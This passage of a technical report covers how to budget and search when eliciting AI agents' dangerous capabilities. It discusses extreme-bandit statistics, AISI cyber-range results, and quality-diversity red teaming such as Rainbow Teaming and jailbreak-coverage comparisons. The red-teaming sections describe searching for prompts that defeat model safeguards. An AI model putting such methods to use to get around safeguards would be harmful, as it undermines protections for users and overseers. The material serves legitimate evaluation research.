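EvalAlloc's lead over full evaluation is less than one standard error in both frameworks, based on the spread across three seeds. On HoVer with ShinkaEvolve, for example, EvalAlloc scored 0.728 (standard deviation 0.085) and full evaluation scored 0.727 (standard deviation 0.018). The results therefore suggest that EvalAlloc reaches similar quality with about half as many runs, but three seeds can't rule out that it is a point or two worse. The percentage saved in money may also be smaller than the reduction in runs, because better scaffolds tended to use more tokens per task. With ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc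 used 52 percent as many runs as full evaluation but 65 percent as many tokens.

The search and the final choice need different evidence. Modifying the second-best scaffold instead of the best during the search may waste one proposal, or even lead to a better scaffold, but no later step corrects a wrong final choice. On DROP and HotpotQA, Luo and colleagues found that new proposals were nearly as good when each scaffold was scored on random tasks as when it was fully evaluated, but improved little without any scores. When they left out the final selection stage, the average score with ShinkaEvolve fell from 0.708 to 0.691.

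Scores also have to be comparable during the search. The first ten scaffolds have results on all 300 tasks, but later ones have results mostly on tasks chosen because scaffolds differ on them, so raw averages can't be compared directly. Luo and colleagues replayed 24 complete searches to compare raw averages with model-adjusted scores. The two ranked scaffolds about equally well overall, but the shortfall of the ten scaffolds the search would have picked as best was more than twice as large with raw averages.

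The results without scores seem to conflict with those of Gideoni and colleagues, whose independent sampling did well with no feedback. This may be because independent sampling starts afresh each time, while the frameworks in Luo and colleagues' test seem to have kept building on earlier scaffolds without knowing which were good.

EvalAlloc's settings don't fit the worked case, where testing ten configurations on all 200 tasks would use 2,000 of the 2,304 runs. A smaller version could have a language model write 40 configurations and run each on the same 30 tasks, which takes 1,200 runs. Running the best eight on 100 more tasks takes 800, and running the best two of those on the remaining 70 takes 140. Skipping the other 164 runs would save $820, which would pay for about five hours of expert time.

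The first 30 tasks should be a random sample that covers every hazard. Like Ndzomga's filter, EvalAlloc would leave out any task that no early scaffold solved. If the first ten scaffolds fail every task, EvalAlloc has no basis for choosing among them.

### How much depends on the writer

Language models differ greatly in how well they improve a scaffold. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, gave five models the same job on four harmless benchmarks, including GAIA and a set of computer tasks called Terminal-Bench. Each model received a simple scaffold and enough runs to cover the development tasks four times and the validation tasks four times. It could edit the code freely before naming a final version, which the researchers then scored on held-out tasks. They measured

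gain = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score),

the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved.

On OfficeQA, which asks questions about a collection of documents, the starting scaffold scored 34 percent. Claude Opus 5 raised this to about 76 percent, a gain of 0.63. GPT-5.6 Terra, working through the same coding program, raised it to about 43 percent, a gain of 0.14. Across the benchmarks, switching writers changed the gain by 0.142 on average, while switching coding programs changed it by 0.079. Most combinations had only two searches, so the results separate the strongest and weakest writers but not those in between.

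An evaluator who uses the weaker writer could conclude that the model under test has little room for improvement, even though a better scaffold would more than double its score. The EU Code's standard that an evaluator's elicitation match that of misusers therefore has to cover the writer too.

Ursekar and colleagues also found that models that tried changes to more parts of the scaffold, such as its prompt, step limit and tools, gained more on all four benchmarks. Models that spent a larger share of their actions reading evaluation output gained less, with correlations from −0.31 to −0.64. Neither result shows cause and effect, since a weak model may read more because its edits keep failing. Little of this reading was of detailed transcripts, which only seven of the 111 searches requested. The scores for individual tasks may have been enough to locate most faults.

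### Three uses of an expert's hour

A human expert can write configurations, read transcripts to repair faults, or grade answers. The best evidence on writing comes from the mathematical problems in Gideoni and colleagues' study. ShinkaEvolve matched its best published result on a circle-packing problem in all three searches when its prompt included an expert's hints, and in one of three without them. That difference could easily be luck. Rewriting another problem so that the search covered a wider class of solutions had a clearer effect. Every method lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 on the original version, and to 0.3482 on the new one. An expert who adds a missing tool to an agent might help in the same way, by letting the search reach configurations it otherwise couldn't.

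Advice written for one system may not help another. Both simple methods did worse on circle packing with ShinkaEvolve's hints than with none.

Transcripts are most useful when a fault makes a configuration's score misleading, as when some features in Sengupta and Wang's coding agent never took effect. Reading every transcript would take too long, so an expert could start with configurations that did much worse than similar ones and with strong configurations that fail a whole family of tasks.

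Grading is the slowest of the three if an expert has to mark every answer. At ten minutes each, 36 answers take six hours. Agrawal and colleagues point out that graders' written explanations can go to the language model that writes the next prompt, so grading can also improve the search.

Most published figures on elicitation time are totals. METR's figure of two to three engineer-weeks for two models works out to 40 to 60 hours per model, or $6,000 to $9,000 at the worked case's hourly rate. The AI Security Institute's figure is one to two weeks. Neither separates the time spent on writing, repair and grading, so it isn't possible to tell from them which use of an hour brings the largest gain.

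### Hours and runs as two currencies

Suppose an expert is available for 40 hours at no charge to the evaluation budget, and the evaluator has 720 runs left. Two activities could improve on the current best configuration, with these invented costs and chances:

| Activity | Hours | Runs | Chance of an improvement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Write a new configuration and test it | 1 | 36 | 5% |
| Read transcripts, repair a configuration and retest it | 4 | 36 | 16% |

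Writing new configurations produces more improvements per expert hour than repair does (0.05 against 0.04), but repair produces over three times as many per run. Writing alone uses up the runs after 20 configurations, with half the hours unspent, and produces one improvement on average. Repair alone uses up the hours after ten configurations, with half the runs unspent, and produces 1.6. Combining seven repairs with 12 new configurations takes 40 hours and 684 runs, and produces 1.72 improvements on average.

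If the evaluator has to pay for the expert, expert hours and runs can both be converted into dollars. At $150 an hour and $5 a run, writing costs $330 per attempt and repair costs $780. The chance of an improvement per $1,000 is about 15 percent for writing and 21 percent for repair. Writing is the better use of money only if an expert hour costs more than $495.

The comparison changes again if the expert also has to mark all 36 answers. Writing then takes seven hours per configuration and repair takes ten, so 40 hours cover only four repairs, but repair gives more than twice as much per hour as writing. An automatic grader, with expert checks on a random sample, would free most of the time spent marking.

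These chances will fall as the easy faults run out, so the evaluator should update them after every few attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* how badly a search can do if it ignores costs. In their example, K directions give equal gains, but one is cheap and the others cost κ times as much. With a large budget, a rule based only on gains can achieve as little as about 1/K + 1/κ of the best possible total, which is 43 percent for three directions and a tenfold difference in cost. Trying each direction once and then choosing by gain per unit of cost gets close to the best total in this example.

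Their method, CostAda, applies this idea to language models writing programs. In 13 of 16 tests, it needed at most half the budget to match the strongest rival's final result. Its only costs are for the models that write and advise, whereas in an agent evaluation the test runs usually cost the most. Its rule of requesting advice only if enough budget remains to test the resulting ideas is still useful here. In the example, 720 runs can test at most 20 new configurations, so an expert who spent the available week writing 40 would waste half of that time.

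## Searching for the highest result instead of the best average

A configuration with a mediocre average can still produce the best single result. Suppose each run of a long task is scored between 0 and 1 for how far the agent gets. A steady configuration averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an erratic one averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the scores are roughly normal, the highest of 100 runs is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is 0.63 for the steady configuration and 0.80 for the erratic one.

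A search for the best average would drop the erratic configuration early, because its average is lower about 99 percent of the time after six runs of each. That would be the right decision for someone who can make at most six attempts, since the steady configuration has the higher expected best score up to that point. From the seventh attempt on, the erratic configuration has the higher expected best score. The evaluator therefore has to decide how many attempts matter before judging which configuration is best.

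The spread in scores also has to come from the model. If it comes from an inconsistent grader, the highest score mostly reflects the grader's largest overestimate. Even with a perfect grader, a top score is partly luck, so learning how often the configuration can repeat it requires fresh runs.

### Extreme regret

Carpentier and Valko (2014), in *Extreme bandits*, study searches in which only the highest value counts. One of their examples is network security, where the compromised machine may be the one that suddenly opens the most outgoing connections. They measure a search by its extreme regret:

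extreme regret = (highest score expected from T runs of the best single configuration) − (highest score expected from the search's own T runs).

"Best" here means the configuration with the highest expected maximum over T runs. In the example, spending all 100 runs on the steady configuration gives an extreme regret of 0.18. Splitting the runs equally gives only about 0.05, because 50 runs of the erratic configuration have an expected maximum of 0.75. The expected maximum rises slowly as runs accumulate, so wasting half the budget lowers it only slightly if the other half goes to the right configuration.

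### Estimating the tail

Cicirello and Smith introduced the problem in 2005 as the max k-armed bandit. *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky, 2021) describes the original kind of application, choosing among randomised methods for hard combinatorial problems. Each restart is worthwhile only if it beats the best solution so far.

The early algorithms relied on extreme value theory, which describes the highest of many independent draws. After rescaling, that maximum can converge to only three families of distribution: Gumbel for moderate tails, Fréchet for heavy tails and Weibull for some bounded scores. Cicirello and Smith, and then Streeter and Smith in 2006, assumed that the rewards themselves followed such a distribution exactly. Streeter and Smith also proposed ThresholdAscent, which makes no such assumption, but proved no guarantee for it.

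Carpentier and Valko's algorithm, ExtremeHunter, needs only the upper tail to have a known form. For large x, it assumes

chance of a score above x ≈ C × x^(−α),

where α is the tail index and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The expected maximum of n runs is then about

(nC)^(1/α) × Γ(1 − 1/α),

where Γ is the gamma function and α must exceed 1. If α is 2, four times as many runs double the expected maximum. If α is 4, they raise it by only 41 percent.

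ExtremeHunter runs every arm a minimum number of times and estimates its α and C. It then repeatedly runs the arm whose expected maximum would be highest if C were as large, and α as small, as the arm's results plausibly allow. Like UCB-E, this favours arms with few runs. Achab, Clémençon and colleagues (2017), in *Max K-armed bandit*, give the estimate of the tail index as

α ≈ log(number of scores above eʳ / number of scores above eʳ⁺¹).

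With 40 scores above the lower threshold and 10 above the higher one, α is about log 4, or 1.4.

Achab and colleagues also show that a simpler version has the same guarantee. It makes the same opening runs and then uses the rest of the budget on one arm. Neither version fits the budget in the worked case. The formula for the opening runs contains an unspecified constant. If it were 1, each configuration would need at least 3,600 runs, which is more than the whole budget of 2,304.

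### Comparing maxima fairly

An arm with 60 runs has had more chances at a high score than an arm with five, so their maxima aren't comparable. Max-Median, the algorithm of Bhatt and colleagues, corrects for this without estimating a tail. Let m be the fewest runs that any arm has had. An arm with N runs gets as its index

its (N/m)th highest score, with N/m rounded up.

If arm A has had 60 runs, B 15 and C five, Max-Median compares A's 12th highest score, B's third highest and C's highest. Each is close to the median of the highest scores you would get from repeated samples of five runs of that arm. Max-Median usually runs the arm with the highest of these scores, but sometimes picks one at random, less often as the search goes on.

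Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann (2022), in *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits*, take another route, the quantile of maxima or QoMax. It has three steps:

1. Divide an arm's runs into equal batches.
2. Take the highest score in each batch.
3. Use the median of those maxima, or another chosen quantile, to compare arms.

With 36 runs in six batches of six, a single score of 0.9 affects only one batch. Baudry and colleagues proved that if one arm's tail dominates the other's and the batches are large enough, the chance of ranking the arms wrongly falls exponentially with the number of batches. That chance can fall much more slowly if the arms' overall maxima are compared directly.

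The batch size needs to match the question. A configuration that scores 0.9 in 3 percent of runs and 0.4 otherwise reaches 0.9 in only 17 percent of batches of six, so the median of the batch maxima is usually 0.4. With batches of 100, it reaches 0.9 in 95 percent of them. The evaluator should keep a record of the 0.9 whatever statistic is used to choose the next run, because the model did achieve that score.

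QoMax also needs many runs when there are many configurations to compare. Baudry and colleagues' simplest algorithm explores all the arms and then commits to one. For a budget of 2,304 runs, their recommended settings require about 60 batches of eight, or 480 runs, per configuration. Testing all 64 configurations would take about 30,720 runs, 13 times the budget. Testing four finalists would take about 1,920, which fits only if the evaluator already has a way to choose them with few runs. A second version, QoMax-SDA, compares the most-tested arm with each of the others in rounds and doesn't require the budget in advance.

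### What no method can guarantee

All these guarantees rest on assumptions about the scores, and Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2016) proved in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* that some assumption is unavoidable. They measure a search method by how many times as many runs it needs to match the result of running only the best single arm for that budget. For any search method with K arms, they constructed cases in which this ratio keeps returning to about K as the budget grows. Trying every arm equally often already achieves a ratio of about K.

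Their construction distributes a sequence of increasingly good and increasingly rare results among the arms at random. Earlier results don't indicate which arm holds the next better one, so the best arm keeps changing as the budget grows.

The same difficulty arises in the earlier case, where one of the 64 configurations succeeds 1 percent of the time and the others never do. All the configurations look the same until the first success, so an evaluator has to spread runs across all 64 and needs about 64 times as many runs as someone who knew which one worked.

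The theorem rules out any method that is guaranteed to beat equal sharing whatever the scores look like. As Nishihara and colleagues note, a method could still do better when early results carry information. Partial scores, similar configurations and transcripts can all provide such information.

Nishihara and colleagues also show that the best plan may mix arms. Suppose two runs are left. One configuration always scores 0.5, and another scores 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The expected maximum is 0.5 from two runs of the first, 0.44 from two runs of the second, and 0.625 from one run of each. An evaluator looking for a high result can therefore gain from keeping both a reliable configuration and a risky one, whereas best-arm identification would select only one.

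### Bounded scores in automated machine learning

The closest practical use of these methods is in automated machine learning, where software chooses a type of model and tunes its settings. *Put CASH on Bandits* (Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger, 2025) treats each type of model as an arm. Each pull tests one more combination of settings for that type, and the reward is the model's score. The user keeps only the best model found, so a type's average score across its settings doesn't matter.

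An initial check of the score distributions used 200 tuning steps per model type, repeated 32 times, on four benchmarks of tabular data. The scores were bounded and clustered near the top of each model type's range, with a longer tail on the low side. ExtremeHunter assumes nearly the opposite, a heavy upper tail.

Their algorithm, MaxUCB, gives each arm the index

highest score so far + (a × log t / n)²,

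where t is the number of pulls so far, n is the arm's own share of them and a is about 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1. The bonus shrinks much faster than in UCB-E. At t = 64, an arm with five pulls gets a bonus of 0.17 and one with 13 gets 0.03. A fast decline suits scores that crowd near the top, because a few pulls then come close to the arm's limit.

On one benchmark of 30 tasks, MaxUCB beat an ordinary Bayesian search over all model types and settings together on 24. QoMax-SDA beat that search on nine tasks, and Max-Median beat it on six. On another benchmark, MaxUCB beat the Bayesian search by 64 tasks to 39, but a method that allows for arms that improve as they are tried more did slightly better, by 68 to 35. In some of those tasks, the best model type changed during the search. The best scaffold could likewise change during elicitation if an expert keeps improving one of them.

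*Put CASH on Bandits* argues that Nishihara and colleagues' result doesn't apply here, because their counterexamples require good scores to be far rarer than they are in tuning data. A follow-up, *In-Context Decision Making for Optimizing Complex AutoML Pipelines* (2025), instead samples a plausible maximum for each arm from a predicted distribution and chooses the arm with the highest sample.

An evaluator could copy the two-level design by treating each of five scaffolds as an arm and testing a new prompt and set of tools in the chosen scaffold on each pull. The worked case allows 64 pulls at 36 runs each. But hard tasks are likely to give mostly low scores and a few high ones, and Rezaei Balef and colleagues found that MaxUCB performs worse when the score distribution departs from the shape it assumes. Each measured success rate would also have a standard error of up to 8 percentage points,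 so MaxUCB would tend to favor scaffolds that scored high by luck.

### Pass-or-fail tasks

If a run can only pass or fail, the highest possible score arrives with the first success. The quantity of interest becomes the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A configuration that succeeds 2 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes 149 attempts, which costs $745 at $5 per attempt.

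On a single task, the configuration with the highest success rate is also the most likely to succeed at least once in k attempts, for every k. An extreme bandit should therefore look for the same configuration as ordinary best-arm identification, though it can stop at the first success. The best configuration for each goal can differ when the evaluator averages over several tasks, as in the earlier example where one configuration solved the same 30 percent of tasks every time and another had a small chance of solving each task.

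An average success rate can also overstate what repeated attempts will achieve. Suppose a configuration averages 2 percent because it has a 4 percent chance of success on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. After 100 attempts per task, it will have solved about 49 percent of the tasks, compared with 87 percent if its chance were 2 percent on every task. The evaluator should calculate the chance of at least one success in k attempts for each task, then average those chances.

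The extreme-bandit algorithms have little information to use here. Until a configuration succeeds, they all have a highest score of zero, so MaxUCB shares the runs equally. Once one succeeds, MaxUCB keeps running it, even though its maximum can't rise any further. If every configuration has had 36 runs, Max-Median gives the same index to one that succeeded once and one that succeeded every time.

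Heavy-tail methods also fail for graded scores capped at 1. ExtremeHunter estimates α by comparing how many scores exceed higher and higher thresholds, and none can exceed 1. Bhatt and colleagues note that with bounded scores, any method that keeps trying every arm achieves vanishing extreme regret. Equal sharing does this too, so the guarantee doesn't help an evaluator choose a method. An uncapped measure, such as the number of distinct software flaws an agent finds, might have a heavy tail, but the evaluator would have to check that it does.

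### Steps and completed runs in a network attack

The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack, gives both a graded score and a pass-or-fail result. The agent must cross about 20 machines in four parts of a company network and reach a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, which give a coarser measure of partial progress.

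In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first completed runs. Mythos Preview finished three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 finished none and averaged 16. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the 6-step difference between the models therefore came from the complete runs, which the averages alone don't show.

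Both measures put Mythos Preview ahead, but they could disagree about two configurations of one model. For example, one configuration might always stop at step 20, while another stops at step 8 in 90 percent of attempts and finishes the rest. The first averages 20 steps and the second 10.4, but only the second can reach the database, and it has a 65 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. Published results don't show how common such reversals are, because AISI compares models, not scaffolds or prompts for one model.

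Step counts are still useful early in a search, before any run has finished, and they show where agents get stuck. On AISI's other range, which simulates an industrial control system, the first version of Mythos Preview never finished because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so the result is weak evidence of its ability to attack the industrial equipment. A configuration that gets past such an obstacle could gain many steps at once, so an evaluator shouldn't extrapolate smoothly from an average.

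Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the completion rate. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and AISI later reported three of ten. With three successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The chance of at least one success in five attempts would then be between 29 percent and more than 99 percent.

Newer models have since become reliable on a harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error gave the models more initial access than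 AISI had intended, so the runs don't show that the models could have broken in from outside.

Searching for better configurations gains nothing when every run already succeeds. It might have mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol, since Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI thinks better scaffolding, larger budgets or human guidance could improve results. But long runs are expensive. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, the worked case's budget pays for 68 runs, roughly one per configuration. A configuration with a 2 percent chance of success would almost always fail its only run.

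### When one success is enough

Whether a rare success is dangerous depends on how much failures hurt the attacker. An attacker looking for a flaw in a copy of a program can fail in private as often as they like. If each attempt costs $5 and 2 percent succeed, each success costs $250 on average, so the average success rate makes the threat look much smaller than it is.

Failures in a defended network can alert the defenders. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker shut out for good. The chance of eventually succeeding is then

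p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

| Success rate per attempt | d = 0 | d = 10% | d = 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 100% | 17% | 4% |
| 30% | 100% | 81% | 46% |

With no risk of being shut out, both configurations eventually succeed and differ only in cost. When half of all failures end the attack, the reliable configuration is more than ten times as likely to succeed. AISI's results on The Last Ones correspond to the first column, because that range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

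The attacker also has to recognise a success. Software can try a hundred exploits and keep the one that works, because a working exploit gives access. But a laboratory protocol may look convincing and be wrong, and a novice who receives 100 versions, two of them good, may have no way to tell which to use. Picking at random still gives a 2 percent chance of getting a good one. Testing each version in a laboratory would reveal the good ones, but it takes time and materials.

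Reliability also matters more when a plan has many steps and failed steps can't be retried. If each of 32 steps succeeds 98 percent of the time, independently, the whole plan succeeds 52 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it succeeds only 3 percent of the time. An agent that can notice and repeat a failed step does much better, which is one reason to give it a scaffold that saves its progress.

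An evaluator can estimate k, the number of attempts a realistic misuser could make without being stopped, and rank configurations by their expected best result in k attempts. When k is 1, this is the ordinary average. For larger k, the evaluator can estimate it by taking the highest score in every possible group of k runs from a configuration and averaging those highest scores. Four runs that scored 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 average 0.425, but their expected best of two is 0.6. On pass-or-fail tasks, the same calculation estimates the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

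Successive halving can rank configurations by this number instead of the average, provided each has had at least k runs on the task. In the worked case, it can use k = 6 from the first cut if all six runs go to the same hard task, but the estimate is then just each configuration's highest score. The estimate is steadier after the second round, when each remaining configuration has had 18 runs. For k = 100, the budget would cover 100 runs each for only 23 of the 64 configurations, and estimating the best of 100 from fewer runs would again require an assumption about the tail.

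## Covering many kinds of hazard: quality-diversity search

A search for the highest result can concentrate on one hazard and leave the others almost untested. In the earlier example with three configurations, an evaluator who chose A for its high average would report a 10 percent success rate in biology, even though B reaches 36 percent there.

Automated red teaming uses a program to look for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a search guided by a single harm score can keep selecting one family of prompts. Quality-diversity search instead looks for the best example of each kind of prompt.

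### MAP-Elites

The standard method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe with the example of robot design. The user chooses a score, such as speed, and some descriptors, which are the features on which the examples should differ, such as height and weight. The search then looks for the fastest robot of every height and weight:

1. Choose the descriptors.
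2. Divide each descriptor into ranges or categories. Each combination of them is a cell.
3. Test some random examples and keep the best one in each cell, called the elite.
4. Pick a stored example at random and make a changed copy.
5. Test the copy and work out which cell it belongs to. Store it if that cell is empty or if it beats the current holder.

The last two steps repeat until the budget runs out. A copy competes only with the current holder of its cell, so a fast, light robot can't replace a slow, heavy one. A copy can also land in a different cell from its parent, which lets progress on one kind of robot help with another. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of some elites, most had a parent nearby on the grid, but lines of descent often crossed large parts of it.

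For an evaluator, the examples are configurations and the score is the success rate. Suppose the descriptors are eight hazard areas and six levels of actor skill, from novice to professional team, which makes 48 cells. The hazard area determines which tasks to run, and the skill level limits the configuration, since a novice couldn't build an elaborate scaffold.

The evaluator can choose any of these cells directly, whereas a robot designer has to build and test a robot to learn which cell it belongs in. Mouret and Clune point out that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when a search can move through the cells directly, because the search can then visit them all. The evaluator still has to find a good configuration for each cell, and the configurations in neighbouring cells are natural starting points.

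### Coverage and the quality-diversity score

*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) defines the two usual measures:

coverage = number of filled cells / number of all cells

QD-score = sum of the scores of all the elites.

Suppose one search fills all 48 cells with configurations that succeed 10 percent of the time, and another fills only 12 cells but reaches 50 percent in each. The first has 100 percent coverage and a QD-score of 4.8, while the second has 25 percent coverage and a QD-score of 6.0. If the danger threshold is a 25 percent success rate, only the second search has found configurations above it, but it has left 36 cells empty.

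Coverage also depends on what counts as a filled cell. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) distinguishes the cells a search has visited from those in which it found a failure. An evaluator could visit all 48 cells with one run each for $240, which would be full coverage if visited cells count as filled, even if no run found a failure.

Coverage also depends on how many cells each example is allowed to fill. In *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026), the grid was full from the start when each sound could take every cell where it beat the current holder. When each sound could take only its best cell, coverage reached 57.4 percent. The same issue arises with skill levels. An expert can use any prompt that a novice could write, so one success at the lowest level could fill all six cells of its hazard area.

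### Forty-eight runs a cell

Spreading the 2,304 runs evenly gives each of the 48 cells 48 runs, which is too few to try all 64 configurations in every cell. The evaluator might instead try eight configurations in each cell, six times each.

The highest of eight such scores usually overstates the configuration's true success rate. If all eight configurations truly succeed 20 percent of the time, the highest measured rate will average about 45 percent. MAP-Elites makes the problem worse, because a configuration with a lucky score keeps its place in the grid until another one scores higher. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) explains that the usual methods assume a retest would give the same score and descriptors. *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains* (2023) calls the grid that such a search reports "illusory" and compares it with a corrected grid made by retesting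 every stored example.

One remedy is to repair the grid after the search. Grillotti, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, present a method that looks for examples whose results hold up when repeated. They report that it improves the quality and coverage of a grid by at least 50 percent. An evaluator with 48 runs per cell could more simply use successive halving within each cell. Eight configurations would get two further runs each, the best four would get four more each, and the best two would get eight more each. The two finalists would then have 14 runs each, and the standard error at a 30 percent success rate would still be 12 percentage points.

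A coarser grid helps more. Using two skill levels instead of six leaves 16 cells with 144 runs each, and the same three rounds give each finalist 42 runs. The standard error falls to 7 points, but the evaluator can no longer tell a novice from a slightly trained amateur.

### A bandit over cells

Equal sharing spends as much on cells where nothing improves as on cells where each new configuration beats the last. Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021), in *Monte Carlo Elites*, treat the choice of what to vary next as a bandit problem. In one version, each cell is an arm with the index

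w/n + (1/√2) × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the search has picked that cell, w is the number of those picks that produced a copy good enough to store, and N is the total number of picks. The search takes the cell with the highest index, and any filled cell it has never picked goes first.

Suppose one pick in the worked case means testing a changed configuration six times, so the budget allows 384 picks. After 192 picks, a cell with three improvements in six picks has an index of 0.50 + 0.66 = 1.16. A cell with no improvements in three picks has an index of 0.94, so the search returns to the first cell.

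Suppose that over the whole budget, 12 cells improve on 30 percent of picks and the other 36 never improve. The bandit would give each of the 12 about 93 runs and each of the 36 about 33, instead of 48 each. In practice, improvements become rarer as the holders get better. *Multi-Emitter MAP-Elites* (2020), which uses a bandit to choose among search strategies, handles this kind of change by counting only results from the last 50 generations.

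The bandit risks missing hazards in cells where success is rare. If a cell's configurations succeed 5 percent of the time, the chance of seeing no success is 9 percent after 48 runs and 18 percent after 33. The bandit would then estimate a low success rate for the cell, which may hold the hazard the evaluator most needs to know about. Guaranteeing every cell 40 runs would lower the chance of seeing no success to 13 percent and leave 384 runs for the bandit to distribute.

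### Diversity against a single objective

Sfikas and colleagues also tested a greedy rule, which always varies the best example found so far, as a search for one maximum would. The table gives their results for designing mazes. They ran 60 versions of the problem and compared each rule with eight others on each version, which makes 480 comparisons. The numbers are how many of these each rule won by a statistically significant margin:

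| What to vary next | Best single maze | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The best maze so far | 384 | 1 | 2 |
| Bandit over cells | 106 | 426 | 420 |
| Bandit over stored mazes | 219 | 283 | 318 |
| A random stored maze, as in MAP-Elites | 39 | 169 | 155 |

The greedy rule was the best at finding one good maze but filled the grid worse than any other rule. It also found the best single result on a simulated robot arm. But on a mathematical function with many local peaks, it got stuck and found a lower maximum than every other rule. The maze searches had about 40 tests per cell, close to the 48 in the worked case, but a maze gets the same score every time, so none of those tests repeated a measurement.

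Mouret and Clune's results also depend on the problem. When they designed small neural networks, MAP-Elites beat a single-objective evolutionary search on everything they measured, including the best single network. When they designed soft robots, MAP-Elites filled far more of the grid, but its best robot was not significantly faster. The single-objective search concentrated on a few cells, and its robots were closer to the best known for their cells. These results come from an early draft with only five to eight finished searches per method.

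Shihab and Afrin compared search methods on a much smaller grid. They tested a model that grades mathematical reasoning step by step, looking for edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its grade. Their grid had 25 cells, five kinds of edit by five sizes, and each method made 45 tests per solution. The single-objective search found failures in 12 percent of the cells and MAP-Elites in 40 percent. Random search and going through the whole grid both reached 48 percent. Shihab and Afrin acknowledge that testing every cell takes few tests when the grid is this small. The worked case has only 48 cells, so MAP-Elites may not beat an even spread of tests there.

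### Rainbow Teaming and its successors

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied quality-diversity search to red teaming language models. Its grid has ten categories of risk and ten styles of prompt. These tests measure whether a model's safeguards hold, not what the model could do without them, but the search would also work for tests of capabilities.

Rainbow Teaming changes MAP-Elites in three ways. First, it chooses the target cell before writing the new prompt, favouring cells whose holders score low, and a language model then adapts a stored prompt to fit that cell. Second, it discards a new prompt that is too similar to its parent. Third, a second language model compares the results of the new prompt with those of the holder, because a numerical score can't distinguish between two prompts that both reach the maximum.

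Reusing stored examples helped in a test where the search looked for harmless trivia questions that a model would get wrong. The search filled 97 percent of the grid when it reused examples, compared with 90 percent when it wrote every question from scratch.

Later systems changed what the search stores and which models write the prompts. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several prompts in each cell and collected 10,418 different ones for one model, against 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Rainbow Teaming's grid can't hold more than 100, so the higher count doesn't show wider coverage. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses 14 risk categories and 11 styles, for 154 cells. It trains several prompt-writing models and gives each one the styles that model produces most readily. The paper reports 28 percent higher coverage and a 26 percent higher QD-score than earlier methods.

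Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, compared MAP-Elites with single-objective searches on a grid of 625 cells. Every method had 15,000 queries, or 24 per cell. PAIR and TAP are earlier programs that keep revising a prompt towards one goal. The share of cells filled was:

| Search | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 36.3% | 72.3% |
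| PAIR | 61.4% | 63.2% | 58.6% |
| TAP | 41.8% | 25.6% | 30.1% |
| Random | 5.3% | 0.8% | 9.0% |

MAP-Elites covered slightly more than PAIR on one model and far less on another, so a search built for diversity doesn't always cover more. The paper's figures also need some care, because for a fifth method on Llama-3-8B it reports 173 cells above the harm threshold but a coverage of 7.2 percent, which is only 45 cells.

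Coverage and QD-score can be misleading, as GPT-5-Mini's results show. It had the highest coverage of the three models, but none of its filled cells was above the harm threshold. Its QD-score was 213, higher than the 166 of GPT-OSS-20B, which had 146 cells above the threshold, because many mediocre scores added up to more than a smaller number of high ones. An evaluator with a harm threshold should also count the cells above it.

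Measuring coverage of each descriptor separately can also hide gaps in their combinations. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a system for testing agents, covered all nine of its risk categories and all 12 of its strategies within 500 successful samples, but in one of its two settings it had covered only a little over 65 of the 108 combinations by then. In the worked case, eight well-chosen cells could include every hazard area and every skill level while the other 40 were empty.

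### Who draws the grid, and who judges it

MAP-Elites can find only the kinds of hazard that its grid contains, because it can't add new types of cell during a search. Mouret and Clune list this as a drawback. Choosing the score and descriptors also takes expertise, and *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) calls this choice the main difficulty in designing a common version of the method.

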